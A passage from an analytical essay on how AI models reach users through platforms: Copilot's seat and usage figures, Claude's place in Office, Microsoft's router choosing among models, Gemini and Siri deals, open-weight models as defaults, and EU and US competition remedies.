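The January count and the 450 million subscribers used in all three percentages come from *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). The "under 4.5%" figure probably came from the spring count, reported in ChatAI's *Microsoft Says Copilot Hits 20 Million Seats*. Three weeks after that percentage made the news, Microsoft announced that it had passed 30 million seats. The number of seats added in the quarter had more than doubled, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (Law, 2026).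 If the total number of subscribers has grown since January, the last percentage is slightly too high.

In October Microsoft gave no new seat count, but it said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year (Millward 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft may have had a reason to leave out the seat count, but growth that large suggests that people do use the product.

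Some of the growth may come from a larger bundle, Microsoft's E7 licence, which combines Copilot with security software, a system for controlling agents and everything in the cheaper E5 licence. Microsoft says it has sold millions of E7 seats. If a company buys E7 partly for the security software, its employees get the full Copilot whether or not the company would have paid $30 for it separately. As in the earlier example, a rival then has to compete with something the company has already paid for.

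Reports also disagree about how much licence holders use Copilot. According to Windows Latest, only 20% to 30% of them open it in a given week. Microsoft says average weekly engagement is on a par with Outlook and Teams, which UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* interprets as people opening Copilot as often as those two programs. Both could be true if Microsoft's average covers only active users. If 25 of 100 licence holders each open Copilot 20 times in a week, the average is 20 among active users but 5 among all licence holders. The lower estimate may also describe an earlier period, before Microsoft made the more capable agent mode the default.

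### Why Claude could stall in Office

In November 2026 Anthropic made a new push into office software, which worried Microsoft's investors. A week later, The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reported on internal figures about Anthropic's features that work inside Microsoft's programs, such as email sorting. Business Today's *Microsoft data shows Claude struggling to catch up with Copilot in Office* (2026) likewise concluded that Claude had not yet gained significant adoption among businesses that use Office.

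This is consistent with the low number of people who pay for Copilot, because a rival could have even fewer paying users. More than nine in ten commercial subscribers had no paid Copilot licence in July, and most Office users may pay for neither Copilot nor a rival.

Copilot has an obvious advantage in Office because it is built in. Claude is available in Word, Excel and PowerPoint only as an add-in, which someone has to find and install and which depends on a competitor's software. On 24 November the add-in disappeared for people signed in to Office with a personal Microsoft account, according to Claude Status' *Claude for Microsoft 365 add-in missing for some users* (2026). Work and school accounts seemed unaffected. Anthropic had not given a cause, and it may have been an ordinary fault, but a built-in feature is less likely to disappear in this way.

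Employees may also choose Copilot deliberately, because it can use their company's data. When Microsoft announced its Copilot Cowork agent in March, one of its executives told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's equivalent was a fantastic tool but had no access to a company's data in the cloud. If employees choose Copilot because it can find last week's meeting notes, they are choosing the better product for that job. Copilot is better at it because Microsoft holds the notes, so a rival can't catch up just by training a stronger model.

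There are reasons to be cautious about the evidence against Claude. Microsoft collected the data and benefits from the conclusion. Its figures cover only work inside Office, so they miss anyone who writes a report in Claude's own app and pastes it into Word. Anthropic's features were also new. Claude may be doing more of the work in Office than the use of Anthropic's own features suggests, because Copilot runs partly on Claude.

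### The channel's owner picks the model

Microsoft first built Copilot entirely on OpenAI's models. In summer 2025 customers were complaining that it was unreliable and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, according to an account in The Information summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna recalls, because Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI let it use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. He won over Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better calculations in Excel and made better-looking slides.

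Microsoft began adding Claude to Copilot in September 2025. By March 2026 it was available throughout Copilot Chat, after working only in Excel and a research agent. Then OpenAI's models caught up, and Lamanna had Copilot's agent mode use them more again because Microsoft pays nothing extra for them. A program called a *router* now sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it without loss of quality. By October, 90% of Copilot queries used this automatic mode.

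Most of the people making those queries therefore never chose between OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's staff, who had tested both, chose for them, and a great deal of work moved from one lab to the other without users having to do anything. This avoids the obstacle that kept people on Google. A model inside another company's product doesn't need a familiar name, because that company has to try it, not the user.

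Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products, expects this to become more common. It argues that as the differences between models narrow, the choice of model matters less to customers and the platform is likely to make it for them. Nadella has made a similar case. In July he told investors that "models are an input", as Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, and in October he described automatic routing as a competition among models for every prompt. Microsoft has a commercial reason to favour this idea, since it sells the layer that would run the competition, but its behaviour is consistent with what it says. It has changed its mix of suppliers at least twice in little more than a year.

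Being picked is still valuable to a model developer. Parekh reports that Microsoft is on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot. Across 30 million seats, that is about $67 per seat a year, or $5.60 a month, compared with a list price of $30 a month. The difference is not all profit for Microsoft, because many customers pay less than the list price and Microsoft has other costs. But Anthropic earns this money only as long as Microsoft thinks Claude is worth paying for.

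A closed lab may not get much feedback this way either. Directions on Microsoft notes that Anthropic became a *subprocessor* to Microsoft in January 2026. A subprocessor handles data for another company, normally under that company's instructions, so Anthropic can't treat an Office user as it would treat a Claude subscriber. Microsoft sees whether the user kept the new slide. The fifth premise of the argument from users counts distribution as an advantage for closed labs, but Microsoft controls Copilot's distribution and probably gets much of the feedback too.

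The same router could choose an open-weight model. Suppose three models can all sort a list of invoices well enough. Microsoft would pay Anthropic 10 cents for the job, or spend 3 cents on servers to run an OpenAI model, or 2 cents to run Kimi. The router would choose Kimi if Microsoft had put it on the router's list, but this would save only 1 cent over the OpenAI model, because Microsoft pays no fee for either. In most markets an open-weight model competes with closed models whose owners charge well above cost, but at Microsoft it competes with a closed model that Microsoft can use without a fee, and Microsoft also trains its own models.

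### Gemini and Siri

Google is in a stronger position than Microsoft because it owns both a frontier model and the channels to distribute it. It makes Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, and has been replacing its older voice assistant there with Gemini. But other companies make most Android phones, and in April 2025 a Google executive testified in court that Google had begun paying Samsung that January to install Gemini on its phones.

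Google bundled Gemini more completely than Microsoft bundled Copilot. In January 2025 it stopped selling Gemini as an add-on to Workspace, its office suite, and included it in the business plans. The price of a typical plan rose from $12 to about $14 per user per month, whereas the add-on had cost $20 or more. Nobody can calculate what share of Workspace customers would pay for Gemini separately, because they all pay for it now. Counts of Gemini's users don't measure demand well either, because they combine people who sought it out with people who found it on a new phone.

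Owning a distribution channel has not helped Google everywhere. On Vercel's gateway, where developers choose models freely, Google lost most of its share of tokens in the same months of 2026 that phone buyers were getting Gemini by default.

Apple, by contrast, owns the distribution channel but went to another company for its model. Siri could already pass difficult questions to ChatGPT if the user agreed. In January 2026, Apple and Google said in a joint statement that the next generation of Apple's own models would be based on Gemini and would power a more personal Siri. Apple said it had evaluated the options and found Google's technology the most capable foundation. An iPhone owner who asks the new Siri to find a flight is using a Gemini-based model that Apple chose, and may never see Gemini's name.

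The deal gives Google another way to reach a very large number of people, but it may not give Google their feedback. Apple said its AI would continue to run on its own devices and on servers designed to keep requests private. Apple also keeps the relationship with the user, so it could later move Siri to another company's model or its own, as Microsoft moved work from OpenAI to Anthropic and back.

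An open-weight model would suit Apple's arrangement in some ways, because Apple could download the weights, change them and run them on its own servers without negotiating. Its choice of a closed model suggests that it valued capability, or confidence in the supplier, more than the freedom to adapt the weights. Apple can afford a fee that a smaller phone maker might not pay, so its choice may not be typical.

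### Open-weight models as defaults

Open-weight models have been defaults in several large products. The largest was probably Meta AI, the assistant that Meta put into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. In 2024 Meta ran it on Llama 3, whose weights anyone could download. Most people who typed a question into WhatsApp's search bar had presumably never compared Llama with another model. They had no say in Meta's choice of Llama or in its later shift of focus to its Muse models.

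Meta owned both the apps and the model, so publishing the weights had little to do with Llama's place in those apps. DeepSeek, by contrast, was an outside supplier. Within weeks of its R1 model attracting worldwide attention in January 2025, Tencent began testing it in the search function of Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat. Several Chinese phone makers added it to their assistants. These companies could do this quickly because the public weights let them run the model on their own servers. DeepSeek had too few chips at the time to serve so many people.

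A model can lose its place as a default when the product changes owners, as happened at Cursor. People used Composer, which was built on Kimi's weights, for a great deal of professional programming because they had left the model setting on Auto, and they never asked for Kimi. After Cursor was sold to SpaceX, Grok replaced Composer. Moonshot had done nothing wrong and its next model was better, but Cursor's new owner had its own model.

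In these cases, open weights made it easier for the channel's owner to adopt a model but did nothing to stop the owner from replacing it. A closed supplier can sign a contract for several years with a minimum payment. An open-weight developer usually has no contract with the company that ships its model, so it gets no warning when the company switches to another. The company can also keep using the old weights for as long as it likes. Being the default in another company's product may therefore raise an open-weight model's share of use a good deal without giving its developer money or feedback for the next model.

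### What the search remedies would do

Governments have tried to loosen Google's hold on search, and both the EU and the US have extended their measures to AI. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect, because they used it to simulate several remedies for desktop search:

| Simulated remedy | Effect on market share | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of search engines when Chrome is first installed | Bing gains 1.3 points | modest gain |
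| Bing becomes the default in every browser | Bing gains 39 points | lose $73 a year each |
| Bing is the default at first, then users have to choose | Google loses 15 points | almost no change |

The EU already requires a *choice screen*, the menu in the first row, for search engines. It has little effect because people choose what they know. Changing the default has a very large effect but leaves many people with a search engine they dislike. The third remedy gives people time to try Bing and then asks them to choose. In a simulation that removed switching costs, inattention and wrong beliefs, Bing's share rose from 11% to 24%, so most users would have stayed with Google even if they were perfectly informed.

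For assistants, the third remedy would require new phones to come with something other than Gemini and ask their owners to choose an assistant after a few weeks. A regulator would first have to decide which assistant to install. Desktop search had one obvious candidate, but there are dozens of assistants. The best-known closed ones, such as ChatGPT, would have the strongest claim because people would complain least about them. An open-weight developer could take part only with a finished assistant, since phone owners couldn't try out a file of weights.

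The European Commission has focused on access instead. On 16 July 2026 it adopted decisions specifying what Google must do under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. One of the two cases, both opened in January, concerned whether other companies' assistants can use the Android features available to Gemini, and use them as effectively. An assistant that can't respond to a spoken command or act inside another app is at a disadvantage however good its model is, much as Claude was when it couldn't reach a company's data in Office.

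Access to Android helps any company with an assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain first because they already have popular apps. DeepSeek and Moonshot have apps too. But the rule could also help companies that don't train models. A start-up could build an assistant on open weights and, with the same access to the phone as Gemini, compete on privacy or on how well it handled one language. Small open-weight models also have an advantage in running on the phone itself, since a closed lab would have to hand over a copy of its weights to do the same, and most are unwilling to. Fair access to the phone's hardware would matter more for a model running on the phone than for an app that sends every request to a server.

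The other European case concerned search data. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised data on rankings, searches, clicks and views with competing search engines, on fair terms. When the Commission opened the case, one question was whether AI chatbot makers should have access to the data. It would mainly improve a chatbot's web search, a tool any model can use, and would do little to help a model write a contract or repair a program. The studies of Bing and Cliqz suggest that small search engines gain more from such data than large ones, so it could be worth more to a newcomer than to Microsoft or OpenAI.

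The American remedies restrict contracts. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple, Samsung and others $26 billion a year to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive agreements to distribute its search engine, its browser or its Gemini app. He included Gemini to keep Google from using the same kind of contract to dominate AI assistants. He also barred Google from tying its app store to Gemini, so phone makers can get the store without installing Gemini. Both sides appealed.

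Mehta let Google keep paying for placement as long as the deals are not exclusive. Samsung can take Google's money for Gemini and also install Perplexity or ChatGPT, which helps rivals that can pay. Google's $26 billion spending on search defaults is about five times what Nvidia reportedly planned to spend each year on open models, and no developer that gives its weights away has the income to bid on that scale. If phone makers sell placement to the highest bidder, open-weight developers will rarely get it under their own names. Their models could still run inside a phone maker's own assistant, but there the phone maker would save a fee instead of receiving a payment.

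That route depends on the phone maker, and none of these remedies gives its customers a say in it. A rule that lets people replace Siri with another assistant doesn't let them replace Gemini inside Siri. Perhaps it shouldn't, since a company needs to test its product with a particular model and most people don't want to choose one. But this limit means the remedies can affect competition between assistants while leaving the choice of model to a few large companies.

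The European decisions and the American ruling concern Google, so neither applies to Copilot. But in September 2025 the Commission accepted a commitment from Microsoft to sell its office suites without Teams, its program for meetings and messages, at a lower price. The same approach to Copilot would reverse the result in the earlier example. If a firm could save $12 by leaving out the supplier's assistant, keeping it would again be worth only $8, and the firm would choose the rival, worth $17. The rival could be Claude, or an assistant that the firm had built on Kimi and ran itself. Either would still need permission to read the firm's mail and files in Microsoft's cloud, so a discount without that access would mostly help customers who wanted no assistant.
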